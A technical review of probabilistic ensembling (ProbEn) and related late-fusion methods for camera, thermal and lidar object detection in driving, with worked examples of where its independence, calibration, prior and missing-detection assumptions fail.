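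The choice of detector still matters more than that. *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) lists Faster R-CNN, the design that ProbEn's experiments used, at 74.4% on the thermal images and DINO, a newer detector, at 80.6%. *Progressive Pixel-Neighborhood Deformable Cross-Attention for Multispectral Object Detection* (2026) reports 84.2% for its fusion method with one detector and 86.8% with another, but warns that comparisons across detector families are not strictly controlled.

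The same problem affects papers that use ProbEn as a baseline. *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality* (2026) tested it on LLVIP, a set of night-time colour and thermal images, where it reached an AP of 93.4%, compared with 97.2% for the paper's own network, AUNet. On TRNT, which adds near-infrared images, the gap was larger, at 86.3% against 97.1%. But AUNet scored 92.8% on TRNT with the thermal camera alone, more than ProbEn did with three cameras, so weaker underlying detectors may explain much of the difference. The paper also describes adding near-infrared features to each baseline's fused feature maps, but ProbEn fuses detections rather than feature maps, so it is unclear exactly what was tested.

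In the same test, ProbEn processed 7 frames per second and AUNet processed 61. The multiplication takes almost no time. The processing time comes from running a complete detector for every sensor, so it depends on which detectors one chooses.

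## The assumptions behind probabilistic ensembling

The benchmark results for ProbEn measure only how well it ranks detections. Its combined score is a correct probability only if five assumptions hold, all of which are false to some degree on a real road. The assumptions are that each detector's score is a true posterior, the sensors are conditionally independent given the class, the class prior is right, the matched boxes belong to the same object, and a detector provides no evidence when it reports nothing.

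### Scores as true posteriors

Neural networks are often overconfident, and multiplication compounds the error. Suppose two detectors each report a probability of 0.9 for a region where each one's evidence justifies only 0.75. ProbEn multiplies odds of 9:1 by 9:1 to get 81:1, a probability of about 0.988. The justified odds are 3:1 for each detector, which multiply to 9:1, a probability of 0.90. The true risk of a false alarm is therefore 10%, about eight times the 1.2% implied by the combined score.

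Chen and colleagues tested how much calibration matters by dividing the thermal detector's logits by a temperature before fusion. They did not rescale the colour detector's logits, because dividing both sets by the same number does not change the ranking of detections. On KAIST, the best temperature lowered the log-average miss rate (LAMR) only marginally. They conjecture that the scores were already comparable because the two detectors had the same architecture, training loss and labels.

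Scores can be comparable without being correct. In the example above, both detectors' logits are twice as large as they should be, so ProbEn ranks the detections exactly as it would with correct scores. The KAIST experiment therefore can't show that the scores were true posteriors.

Calibration mattered much more when the researchers added GAFF, and the LAMR depended strongly on both the temperature and the shift they applied to GAFF's logits. They suspect GAFF's training was very different, but its code is not public. A shift can do more damage than a wrong temperature because it can turn evidence against an object into evidence for it. If all of a detector's logits are too high by 2, a region that should score 0.27 scores 0.73, and ProbEn raises the combined score when it should lower it.

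One can fit a temperature using labelled data from a single sensor, which is far easier to find than paired data. In the GAFF experiment, however, the researchers judged the settings by the miss rate of the fused detections, which requires paired images and depends on how well the detections are ranked rather than on whether their probabilities are correct.

Older research on combining classifiers gives a reason to prefer averaging when scores are unreliable. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derived both multiplication and averaging from Bayes' rule, then calculated how errors in the scores affect each. If a class has true posteriors P₁, P₂ and so on, and the classifiers' estimates are off by e₁, e₂ and so on, the results change by these factors:

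product: 1 + e₁/P₁ + e₂/P₂ + … (for small errors)

sum: 1 + (e₁ + e₂ + …) ÷ (P₁ + P₂ + …)

Because ProbEn multiplies the detectors' scores, one score near zero can pull the final score close to zero even when the other is high. Suppose the true posteriors for a pedestrian are 0.9 and 0.05, but the second detector reports 0.01. The product falls by 80%, from 0.045 to 0.009, while the sum falls by only 4%, from 0.95 to 0.91. With an even prior, ProbEn's final score drops from 0.32 to 0.08.

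Kittler and colleagues found the same weakness in two experiments. In the first, they verified people's identities from a frontal view of the face, a profile view and a voice recording. Averaging had an equal error rate (the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) of 0.7%, compared with 1.4% for multiplication, which was no better than the voice alone. Shared evidence probably does not explain multiplication's higher error rate, because the three types of data were only weakly correlated for a given person.

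The second experiment combined four classifiers of handwritten digits, each of which was right 91% to 95% of the time. Averaging their probabilities gave an accuracy of 98.05%, while multiplying them gave 84.69%, lower than any single classifier. Some classifiers had given the correct digit a probability of zero, which made its product zero regardless of the other classifiers' outputs. One of them output zero for all ten digits whenever a shape matched none of its stored examples, so multiplication gave no answer.

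These results do not settle whether multiplying scores works for detecting road users. *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers* (van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues, 1998) found multiplication best for combining linear classifiers on a similar task. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proved that the arithmetic and geometric means choose the same class when there are two classes and two classifiers. With an even prior, p₁p₂ exceeds (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) exactly when p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1, so for a pedestrian detector with two cameras, ProbEn's score passes 0.5 exactly when the average does. The two rules still differ in the scores they give and in how they rank detections. Detectors also usually discard boxes with very low scores, so few of the near-zero scores that made multiplication fail on digits would reach ProbEn.

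### Independence given the class

The nuScenes experiment by Cao and colleagues recorded which real objects a camera detector and a lidar detector each found, so we can check independence directly. The camera detector found 57.4% of cars and the lidar detector 71.7%, so they missed 42.6% and 28.3%. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same 12.1% of cars (0.426 × 0.283), but they both missed 23.0%. The table shows the same calculation, in percentages, for every class for which the researchers published figures.

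| Class | Camera found | Lidar found | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 57.4 | 71.7 | 12.1 | 23.0 |
| Truck | 49.4 | 70.7 | 14.8 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrian | 42.1 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| Traffic cone | 47.0 | 44.5 | 29.4 | 38.7 |
| Bicycle | 35.5 | 39.8 | 38.8 | 46.0 |

In every class, the camera and lidar detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The camera detector missed 81% of the cars that the lidar detector missed, compared with 27% of the cars that the lidar detector found.

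ProbEn assumes that the sensors' measurements, rather than their detections, are independent given the class. But if the detections are dependent given the class, the measurements must be too. The camera detector uses only camera data and the lidar detector uses only lidar data, so if the two sets of data were independent given the class, the detections would also be independent.

Annotation errors could explain some of the gap, because detections are scored against the annotated boxes and a wrong box makes both detectors miss. To explain the whole gap for cars, however, about 21% of the annotations would have to be wrong.

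Distance is an obvious shared cause of misses, but it does not seem to be the only one. Among objects 10 to 30 metres away, both detectors would miss 13.2% if their misses were independent, but they missed 19.7%. Beyond 50 metres, the figures are 47.9% and 58.3%. These bands mix several classes, which accounts for part of the gap. Even if distance explained all of the dependence, ProbEn's premise would still be false, because its derivation assumes independence given only the class.

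Weather and surfaces can also affect several sensors at once. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) mentions strong gusts of rain and objects that reflect little. Some conditions affect only one sensor. For example, direct sunlight can blind a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances (*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

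The nuScenes figures do not include thermal cameras, and they cover only missed objects. Bayes' rule also requires independence in empty regions, an assumption that fails if the detectors tend to raise false alarms in the same places.

Neural networks can also make the same errors without sharing a sensor. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured how often image classifiers fail on the same examples. Even with separate training data and different architectures, the errors had a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together. Giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit, to simulate different sensors, lowered the correlation but did not eliminate it. A special training loss could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual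 networks less accurate. By the same measure, the misses in the nuScenes table have a correlation of 0.49 for cars and 0.31 for pedestrians.

Far smaller correlations can undermine a safety calculation. Berk and colleagues modelled three identical sensors, each with one safety-relevant error per 10 million hours, and a system that fails when at least two err together. With independent errors, the system's error rate is 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. A correlation of 0.00001 raises it to 3 × 10⁻¹², about 7 million times the rate an engineer who assumed independence would calculate. That is still much lower than the error rate of one sensor, so the redundancy is useful. The model is synthetic and uses a majority vote in place of real fusion software.

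When detectors share evidence, ProbEn counts it more than once and becomes overconfident. For example, entering one detector's score of 0.8 three times gives a combined score of 0.985.

Real sensors fall somewhere between identical and independent. The correct answer is simple if the prior is even and each sensor provides one equally informative, bell-shaped measurement. Let r be the correlation between the two measurements within a class. Then:

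fused logit = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ (1 + r)

This is ProbEn when r is 0 and the average of the logits when r is 1. Scores of 0.80 and 0.70 combine to 0.90 if r is 0, 0.82 if r is 0.5, and 0.75 if r is 1.

Engineers rarely know r. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) surveys rules for unknown correlations, of which covariance intersection is the best known. For a box coordinate, it replaces ProbEn's sum of inverse variances with a weighted average:

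1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²

Here w is between 0 and 1, and one usually chooses the value that minimizes the variance. If the detectors' standard deviations are 2 and 4 pixels, the best w is 1, so the fused estimate is the more precise detector's, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. ProbEn would give 1.8 pixels. Covariance intersection avoids false precision, but in this case the second sensor does not improve the estimate.

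Chen and colleagues concede that independence may not hold but say ProbEn works anyway. Their tests of different pairs of detectors on KAIST partly support this claim. The table gives the LAMR without box fusion (in per cent, lower is better).

| Pair | Each alone | ProbEn |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, thermal | 18.67, 18.99 | 8.62 |
| Colour, early fusion | 18.67, 19.36 | 9.63 |
| Thermal, early fusion | 18.99, 19.36 | 16.88 |

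The early-fusion network receives both images, so it shares evidence with each of the other detectors. Combining it with either one still improved the result, but by very different amounts. The early-fusion network, with an LAMR of 26.30% by day and 6.61% at night, performs much like the thermal detector, so pairing those two added little. All three detectors are about equally good overall, so the difference in improvement must come largely from how much their errors overlap.

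These gains in ranking don't show that the fused probabilities are correct. If a planner brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds a fixed limit, double counting will make it brake on weaker evidence than its designers intended.

### The class prior

For two classes, ProbEn's rule in odds is:

fused odds = colour odds × thermal odds ÷ prior odds

Because the prior is in the denominator, a lower prior gives a higher combined score. The table shows this for two pairs of scores.

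| Prior probability of a pedestrian | Scores 0.8 and 0.7 | Scores 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

This counterintuitive result follows because each score already includes the prior. If half of all regions contain a pedestrian, a score of 0.3 means the image made a pedestrian less likely. If only one in a hundred does, the image must have provided strong evidence to raise the probability to 0.3, and two such images together make a pedestrian very likely.

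The right prior for this formula is therefore the one the detectors learned during training, which may differ from the frequency of pedestrians on the street. This prior is hard to determine because training procedures commonly limit how many background regions the network sees, as background fills most of any image. The resulting prior matches neither the class frequencies in the annotations nor those on the road.

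Chen and colleagues tried priors based on class counts on FLIR. The background prior made little difference once it exceeded 0.1, and equal priors still worked better.

The unknown training prior is one likely reason. Another is that all three detectors in this test used the same thermal image. With three detectors, ProbEn divides by the prior twice. Cars outnumber bicycles by 10.3 to 1, so the division favours bicycles over cars by a factor of about 107. Suppose each detector gives an object a probability of 0.7 for a car and 0.2 for a bicycle. With equal priors, ProbEn favours the car by 43 to 1. With priors based on the counts, it favours the bicycle by 2.5 to 1. The second result would be correct if the detectors had independent evidence, but if they were three copies of one detector, the right probabilities would still be 0.7 and 0.2.

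Equal priors need no tuning, and when the researchers varied the prior of one class at a time, the best setting gave only marginally higher average precision (AP). But AP is not very sensitive to the prior. With two classes, changing the prior adds the same amount to the logit of every object that both detectors found, so those objects keep their order. Only their rank relative to objects that one detector found can change. The prior can therefore be badly wrong, and make the fused probabilities badly wrong too, with little effect on AP.

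### Matching the boxes

Multiplying two scores makes sense only if they are for the same object. When ProbEn merges the boxes of two people standing close together, one person is missing from the list of detections, and the other's score combines evidence about both.

ProbEn also treats every match as certain. With an intersection over union (IoU) cut-off of 0.5, it multiplies the scores of two boxes with an IoU of 0.51 just as if they coincided, but keeps two boxes with an IoU of 0.49 separate. A more careful rule would estimate the probability of a match. For example, if two boxes scored at 0.80 and 0.70 have a 60% chance of showing the same person, the rule could average the combined score of 0.90 for a match and the 0.80 score for no match, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.86.

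The published experiments hardly test this premise. The two KAIST cameras share a view. FLIR's cameras are misaligned, but all three detectors drew their boxes on the thermal image. ProbEn therefore did not have to match boxes from cameras with different views in either dataset, as it would on most cars.

The FLIR experiment suggests a way around the problem. The feature-level fusion network learned to use the colour image despite the misalignment, and Chen and colleagues then combined its boxes with those of the thermal detector. This leaves the alignment to a trained network, but both detectors then use the thermal image.

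Delays between sensors cause mismatches too. A pedestrian who crosses the road at 1.5 metres per second moves 30 centimetres in a fifth of a second. If the box is 50 centimetres wide, the boxes at the old and new positions have an IoU of only 0.25, so ProbEn would report two people. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists such delays among the software faults that corrupt data before fusion.

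### When one detector reports nothing

If only the colour detector reports a pedestrian, ProbEn keeps its score unchanged. Chen and colleagues justify this by marginalization, which means averaging over all the values that an unknown quantity could have. That is correct if there is no thermal image. But usually there is one, and the thermal detector has processed it without finding anyone. This is an observation, and it has a likelihood ratio:

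likelihood ratio of silence = probability of no detection if a person is there ÷ probability of no detection if nobody is there

Suppose the thermal detector finds 90% of such people and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty places. If it detects nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or 0.105. A colour score of 0.85 has odds of 5.67:1. Multiplying those odds by 0.105 gives 0.60:1, a probability of about 0.37, whereas ProbEn leaves the score at 0.85.

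The lack of a detection is much weaker evidence that no one is there when the detector often misses people. On a hot day, the thermal detector might find only 30% of the people present. The likelihood ratio is then 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, and the combined probability is 0.81, close to ProbEn's 0.85.

The right correction also depends on the object's class. In Cao and colleagues' data, the lidar detector missed 9% of the cars that the camera detector found, but 33% of the pedestrians. The study did not cover false alarms, but if we assume that the lidar detector reports nothing at 95% of the camera's false alarms, a camera-only score of 0.85 should fall to 0.36 for a car and 0.66 for a pedestrian.

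The way ProbEn handles a detector that outputs nothing leads to an odd jump in the scores. Suppose the thermal detector discards every box that scores below 0.05. If it scores a person at 0.04, it outputs nothing, and the colour score of 0.85 stands. If it scores the same person at 0.06, ProbEn multiplies the scores, and the result drops by more than two-thirds to 0.27, even though the thermal evidence for a person is slightly stronger.

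Ignoring a detector when it finds nothing worked well on KAIST, where each camera misses many pedestrians in conditions that suit the other. It is also the cautious choice for a vehicle, because missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking unnecessarily. However, false alarms can also have high scores. *VaLID* (2024), which uses camera detections to verify lidar detections, found that one lidar detector produced false alarms on KITTI at every level of confidence. If the vehicle ignores the camera detector when it finds nothing at those locations, it has no way to lower the false alarms' scores.

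How to treat a missing detection also depends on whether the sensor works. If the thermal camera has lost power, its detector would report nothing whether or not a person was there, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and ProbEn correctly keeps the probability at 0.85. In the first example, a 50% chance that the camera has failed raises the combined probability from 0.37 to 0.76, while a 1% chance raises it only to 0.39. The fusion software therefore needs a separate signal for the condition of each sensor.

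Some broken sensors keep producing data. If a camera's picture freezes, its detector may go on reporting a pedestrian who has already left. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also describes faults in which an outside disturbance combines with wear inside the sensor or a shift in its position. The symptoms of these combined faults may resemble ordinary clutter, so the fusion software may accept them as real detections, and fault detectors designed for single faults may miss them. The paper concludes that perception systems need dedicated fault detection in addition to redundant sensors.

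### Learned late fusion

One can train a small model to combine detections instead of assuming how the detectors behave. The simplest example is the logistic regression that Chen and colleagues tried, which gained little on KAIST. For the equally informative sensors in the formula above, both of its weights would be 1 ÷ (1 + r). But the researchers trained it only on overlapping detections, so it could not learn from cases where one detector found nothing. On FLIR, it and ProbEn both reached an AP of 82.91%, and the researchers attribute the lack of improvement to inconsistent labels.

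*CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) is a more flexible method for combining camera and lidar detections. It takes the boxes from both detectors before non-maximum suppression (NMS), with very low score cut-offs, and projects the lidar boxes onto the image. For each overlapping pair of boxes of the same class, a small network computes a new score from the IoU, the camera score, the lidar score and the distance of the object. Each lidar box keeps the highest score among its pairs.

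This design drops or relaxes most of ProbEn's assumptions. Because the IoU is an input, the network can treat a close match as stronger evidence than a loose one. If a lidar box has no matching camera box, the method sets the IoU and the camera score to −1, so the network can distinguish a missing camera box from one with a very low score. Distance is also an input, so the network can learn that a missing camera box is weaker evidence against a car 60 metres away than against one at 10 metres.

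On KITTI's moderately difficult cars, fusion raised the AP of SECOND, a lidar detector, from 72.55% to 78.45%. It raised the AP of PV-RCNN, a stronger detector, only from 80.28% to 80.67%. Pang and colleagues did not measure how much of these gains came from the way their method handles cases where a detector reports nothing. The method outputs only lidar boxes, so it cannot recover a car that the lidar detector missed, even if the camera detector found it.

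Learned fusion requires training data in which both sensors recorded the same scene, and it can fail in situations that those data do not include. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) studied this in the detection of AI-generated images. Learned fusion was 22.9 percentage points more accurate than taking the highest score, a rule similar to NMS, because one of the detectors raised many false alarms. But the learned model handled missing inputs poorly when its training data had none. Similarly, if CLOCs has been trained only on data from working cameras, it will treat a −1 from a dead camera as if the camera were working and its detector had found no object.

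## Probabilistic ensembling of camera and lidar

A lidar detector outputs a 3D box with a position and size in metres and a heading. A camera detector usually outputs a rectangle in pixels, which gives an object's direction but not its distance. ProbEn can still multiply the two detectors' class probabilities, but it cannot average their boxes, because the boxes have no coordinates in common. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) criticises ProbEn for this and for assuming that the sensors are conditionally independent.

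Before combining any scores, the software has to match the rectangles to the lidar boxes, which it can do in three dimensions or in the image.

To match detections in three dimensions, the software needs a distance for the camera's detection. Some camera detectors estimate one, but a 10% error misplaces a car 40 metres away by 4 metres. The software can also take the distance from the lidar points that fall inside the detection's rectangle when projected onto the image, but some of those points belong to the background.

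To match in the image, the software projects the lidar box into the camera's picture. The size of the projected box follows from a simple formula:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width in metres ÷ distance in metres

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 0.6 metres wide and 1.75 metres tall who stands 25 metres away projects to a rectangle 24 pixels wide and 70 pixels tall. The software can then compute the rectangle's intersection over union (IoU) with the camera's box.

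This avoids estimating distance from the camera, but it provides little check on the lidar's distance. Suppose a person stands 20 metres away and the lidar detector wrongly places them at 28 metres, in the same direction. The projected box has 71% of the correct width and height, so its IoU with a perfect camera box is 0.51, and the two still match at a cut-off of 0.5.

### Combining a lidar box with a camera label

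*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) applies ProbEn's rule to camera and lidar to detect rare kinds of road user. Its main tests use 18 of the classes labelled in nuScenes, whereas the standard benchmark uses 10, ignoring strollers and counting children and police officers as pedestrians. Lidar alone is poorly suited to such distinctions. For example, CenterPoint, a common lidar detector, had an average precision (AP) of 0.1% for children.

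The method combines CenterPoint with Co-DINO, a camera detector that outputs flat boxes. It works as follows:

1. Project the lidar boxes onto the image and match them with the camera boxes by IoU.
2. If two matched detections have the same class, rescale both scores with temperatures and combine them with ProbEn's rule.
3. If their classes differ, keep the lidar's box but use the camera's label and score.
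4. If a lidar detection has no match, multiply its score by 0.4.
5. If a camera detection has no match, delete it.

Only step 2 follows from Bayes' rule. Step 3 does not use the lidar's evidence about the class. Suppose the lidar detector gives an object a probability of 0.90 for an adult and 0.05 for a child, while the camera detector gives 0.45 and 0.50. With equal priors, multiplying the probabilities favours an adult by about 16 to 1, but the method reports a child with a score of 0.50.

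This shortcut makes sense if the lidar detector calls nearly every child an adult, because its 0.90 is then weak evidence. The shortcut also lets the camera correct the lidar's labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Ma and colleagues compared their method with CLOCs, the learned late-fusion method, which combines only detections of the same class. With CenterPoint and the camera detector DINO, their method had an mAP of 51.4%, compared with 40.0% for CLOCs.

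The camera's label can also be wrong. In one scene, the lidar detector labelled a police officer as an adult and the camera detector labelled the officer as a construction worker, so the final label was "construction worker".

### Results on rare classes

On nuScenes, a detection is correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a real object of the same class. The mAP averages the results over four distance limits, from 0.5 to 4 metres, and over all classes. The table gives the mAP in per cent. "Rare" refers to classes with fewer than 5,000 labelled objects.

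| Method | All 18 classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 40.4 | 4.3 |
| CCF | 47.1 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D | 54.6 | 27.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 57.0 | 29.2 |

CCF (2026) is a single network trained on both sensors together. FOMO-3D (2025) trains a network to fuse the detections. On classes with more than 50,000 examples, CCF scored almost as well as the method of Ma and colleagues (79.8% against 80.7%), so it falls behind mainly on the less common classes.

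The researchers also added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Version | All | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detector alone | 40.4 | 77.1 | 4.3 |
| Plus camera detector, matched in the image | 48.1 | 78.8 | 16.9 |
| Plus extra training images for the camera detector | 52.6 | 79.8 | 23.5 |
| Plus temperatures | 54.9 | 80.2 | 27.1 |
| Plus ProbEn's rule | 57.0 | 80.7 | 29.2 |

Most of the gain came from adding a good camera detector. The temperatures and ProbEn's rule together contributed 4.4 of the 16.6 points. Replacing Co-DINO with an older camera detector, YOLOv7, lowered the score by 8.4 points.

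The extra training images complicate the comparison with CCF. Without the extra images, the temperatures or ProbEn's rule, the method was only one point ahead. Being able to use such images is still a real advantage of late fusion, since a camera detector can learn from pictures of strollers that have no matching lidar data.

Matching detections in the image also improved mAP. When the researchers used lidar points to give Co-DINO's boxes a distance and matched them in three dimensions instead, the mAP was 42.9%. That test used a simpler fusion rule, so the fairest comparison is probably with the 52.6% in the table, which is about 10 points higher.

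Projection makes the method sensitive to errors in the angle between the sensors. A one-degree error shifts a box 30 metres away by about half a metre, roughly the width of a person. Random rotation errors lowered the mAP to 54.3% at the 1° setting and to 51.3% at the 4° setting, whereas position errors at the 4-centimetre setting lowered it only to 56.8%.

The results don't show that the scores are correct probabilities. Ma and colleagues call tuning the temperatures "score calibration", but they chose each class's temperatures and prior to maximize AP, which depends only on the order of the scores. They tuned these settings on validation data and evaluated on nuScenes' official validation set. If the two sets overlap, part of the 4.4-point gain may not carry over to new scenes.

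On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, the method had an mAP of 58.6% over 26 classes, compared with 49.9% for CCF.

### Objects that only one sensor detects

Ma and colleagues delete unmatched camera detections because they expect most of them to be false alarms. The lidar detector, CenterPoint, finds about 89% of objects if one ignores the exact class, and a camera box without a lidar match has no reliable distance estimate. But the paper shows that the method also deleted correct camera detections of heavily hidden cars that the lidar detector had missed.

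The camera can therefore reduce the lidar detector's false alarms and wrong labels, but not its misses. Among objects less than 40% visible, CenterPoint alone found 84.1%, and the combined system found 83.2%.

The benchmark probably understates this problem. It leaves out labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar points, as Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) explain in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*. So a person only the camera could have detected may not count as missed.

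When only the lidar detects an object, the method multiplies the score by 0.4, whereas ProbEn would leave it unchanged. The researchers chose this factor by trying different values on validation data. It is reasonable to treat the lack of a camera detection as evidence, but multiplying the score by a fixed factor does not follow Bayes' rule. It reduces a score of 0.9 to 0.36, which divides the odds by 16, and a score of 0.5 to 0.2, which divides them by 4. If the sensors were conditionally independent, the lack of a camera detection would divide the odds by the same number in both cases.

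The factor is also the same by day and at night, although a missing camera detection is much weaker evidence at night that no object is there. If the camera failed completely, no lidar detection could score above 0.4, and a planner that ignored scores below 0.5 would ignore every object.

Deniz and Koçyiğit independently found that lowering unconfirmed lidar scores helps. They used SAM3, a model that outlines every object in an image that fits a text prompt such as "pedestrian", to check CenterPoint's detections on the standard 10 nuScenes classes. Their rule keeps a lidar score if SAM3 finds an object of the same class in the same place, and can otherwise lower it. This raised the mAP from 59.6% to 63.0% without any training, about half the gain from a network trained to fuse the sensors. One version multiplied the score by 0.7 if SAM3 found a different class and by 0.4 if it found nothing,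 and its mAP was 63.5%. Both studies used the same dataset and lidar detector, so their agreement on 0.4 does not show that it would suit another vehicle.

### Likelihood ratios that change with the fog

Fog also makes a low lidar score weaker evidence of an empty road, because a pedestrian in fog may return few lidar points and so get a low score. Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026) replace each detector's score with a likelihood ratio and add a correction for conditions like fog.

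They estimated the likelihood ratios from 4,488 clear scenes in KITTI, with both detectors set to output even very doubtful detections. They then took logarithms, so combining the sensors means adding their log-likelihood ratios to the prior's logit.

There would be too few examples to estimate separate likelihood ratios for every kind of weather, so a small network uses the part of the camera image around the detection to summarize the conditions in one number, the context. For each sensor, a second network takes the context and the sensor's log-likelihood ratio and outputs a correction to add to that ratio. Because each detection has its own context, the correction can differ between a near and a distant person in patchy fog.

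Suppose the camera's log-likelihood ratio for a pedestrian is +1 and the lidar's is −2, with even prior odds. The sum is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. In dense fog, the network might add 1.5 to the lidar's value, because a low lidar score is weak evidence in those conditions. The sum is then +0.5, and the probability rises to 0.62.

The researchers tested pedestrian detection on 1,497 other KITTI scenes, each in clear air and with three densities of artificial fog. The table gives the AP in per cent.

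| Visibility | Camera | Lidar | Fixed fusion | Adaptive fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 43 | 45 | 59 | 61 |
| 75 m | 41 | 33 | 52 | 57 |
| 50 m | 39 | 29 | 48 | 55 |
| 30 m | 37 | 20 | 43 | 50 |

Even with fixed likelihood ratios, fusion was better than either sensor alone at every visibility. The correction added 2 points in clear air and 7 at a visibility of 30 metres. However, the adaptive networks had trained on fog from the same simulation and at the same three densities as the test, while the fixed likelihood ratios came only from clear scenes. The test therefore shows that the method can learn conditions included in its training. It doesn't show that the method would handle real fog, which the researchers leave to future work.

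Some of the gain may be unrelated to fog, because the context network may have become an extra pedestrian classifier. Its input includes the supposed pedestrian as well as the surrounding air, and it was trained on detections labelled as true or false. Venkatachalam and colleagues acknowledge that the context can include the object's appearance, but their comparison does not include a version trained only on clear scenes, which would help to separate the two effects.

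This possibility also affects the mathematics. For each sensor, the exact correction to the likelihood ratio is:

p(context | score, pedestrian) ÷ p(context | score, no pedestrian)

Multiplying the two sensors' corrected ratios is valid only if the context alone gives no evidence about whether a pedestrian is there. If the image region looks like a person, both corrections include that evidence, so it enters the fused probability twice.

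### Giving the fusion network uncertainty estimates

In 2023, Lou and colleagues tried another way to handle bad conditions. Their module, UMoE, adjusts detection scores according to each detector's uncertainty instead of the appearance of the scene. It estimates uncertainty with variance outputs and 10 runs of Monte Carlo dropout.

The camera's and lidar's uncertainties are not directly comparable, because the camera's box variance is in pixels, the lidar's is partly in metres, and the two respond differently to weather. In dense fog, average box uncertainty rose sharply for the camera detector's false alarms but fell slightly for the lidar detector's. UMoE therefore processes each sensor's scores and uncertainties in a separate small network. A third network combines the results and outputs new scores, which go to an ordinary late-fusion method.

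The researchers added UMoE to CLOCs and tested it on cars. They used the KITTI dataset to simulate a camera blinded by strong light, and the STF dataset for real fog and snow. The table gives the AP, in per cent, for moderately difficult cars.

| Test | CLOCs | CLOCs with UMoE |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, clear | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| KITTI, camera blinded | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| STF, clear | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| STF, dense fog | 31.9 | 35.5 |
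| STF, snow | 41.1 | 44.3 |

All the networks in the STF tests were trained only in clear weather, so the improvement in fog is better evidence of adapting to new conditions than the KITTI fog results of Venkatachalam and colleagues. However, the STF fog test included only 88 scenes. With a different lidar detector, UMoE gained 9.4 points in fog but only 0.1 in snow.

It is also hard to tell how much the uncertainty estimates contributed. Lou and colleagues retrained the detectors with dropout and variance outputs for UMoE, and the retraining alone may have changed how the detectors behaved in bad conditions. With the blinded camera, removing either the class uncertainty or the box uncertainty lowered the score by only about 0.2 points. Lou and colleagues did not report a test that removed both but kept the retrained detectors.

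The dropout runs slowed the camera detector from about 40 frames per second to 6.

### Uncertainty that falls even when the sensors disagree

Yang, Zhao and Cheng (2024), in *MMLF*, combine camera and lidar with Dempster's rule, which keeps a separate share of belief for "don't know". Each detector's evidential output gives a belief b for every class and an uncertainty u, and together these add up to 1. For two matched detections, the rule is:

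fused belief in a class = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) ÷ (1 − C)

fused uncertainty = u₁u₂ ÷ (1 − C)

C is the conflict, the sum of the products of the two detectors' beliefs in different classes. Suppose the lidar detector assigns 0.6 to a car, 0.1 to a pedestrian and 0.3 to uncertainty, and the camera detector assigns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The conflict is 0.13, the combined belief in a car rises to 0.86, and the uncertainty falls to 0.07.

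On KITTI, this fusion lowered the average uncertainty for cars from 0.118 to 0.027, which Yang and colleagues interpret as greater reliability. But under Dempster's rule, the fused uncertainty of a matched pair can never exceed the lower of its two detections' uncertainties. If the lidar detector assigns a belief of 0.9 to "car" and the camera detector assigns 0.9 to "pedestrian", each with an uncertainty of 0.1, the fused belief is 0.47 for each class. The fused uncertainty is 0.05, about half that of either detector, even though the two detectors strongly disagree about the class.

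The researchers did not check whether detections with lower uncertainty were more often correct. They show one false car detection, with an uncertainty of 0.120, that their system filtered out. But when only the lidar detects an object, their method keeps the lidar's uncertainty, which averaged 0.118 for cars before fusion. An uncertainty limit strict enough to remove the false detection could therefore also remove many real cars that only the lidar detected.

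## Weighting sensors by uncertainty inside one network

Feature-level fusion combines the sensors' features, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each place or possible object. In a simple version, the network adds the two features for each possible object:

fused feature = α × camera feature + β × lidar feature

Fixed fusion uses the same weights α and β for every object. The alternative is to estimate each sensor's uncertainty for each object or place and give the less certain sensor a smaller weight there.

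The best weights seem to vary with the object and the lighting. In *Cocoon*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2024) changed the ratio of camera to lidar in FUTR3D, a detector trained to weight the two equally. For small, distant objects in daylight, its average confidence score was highest at 7:3 in favour of the camera. Nearby objects and night scenes needed more weight on lidar. These results are only suggestive, because a higher confidence score does not always mean a better detection.

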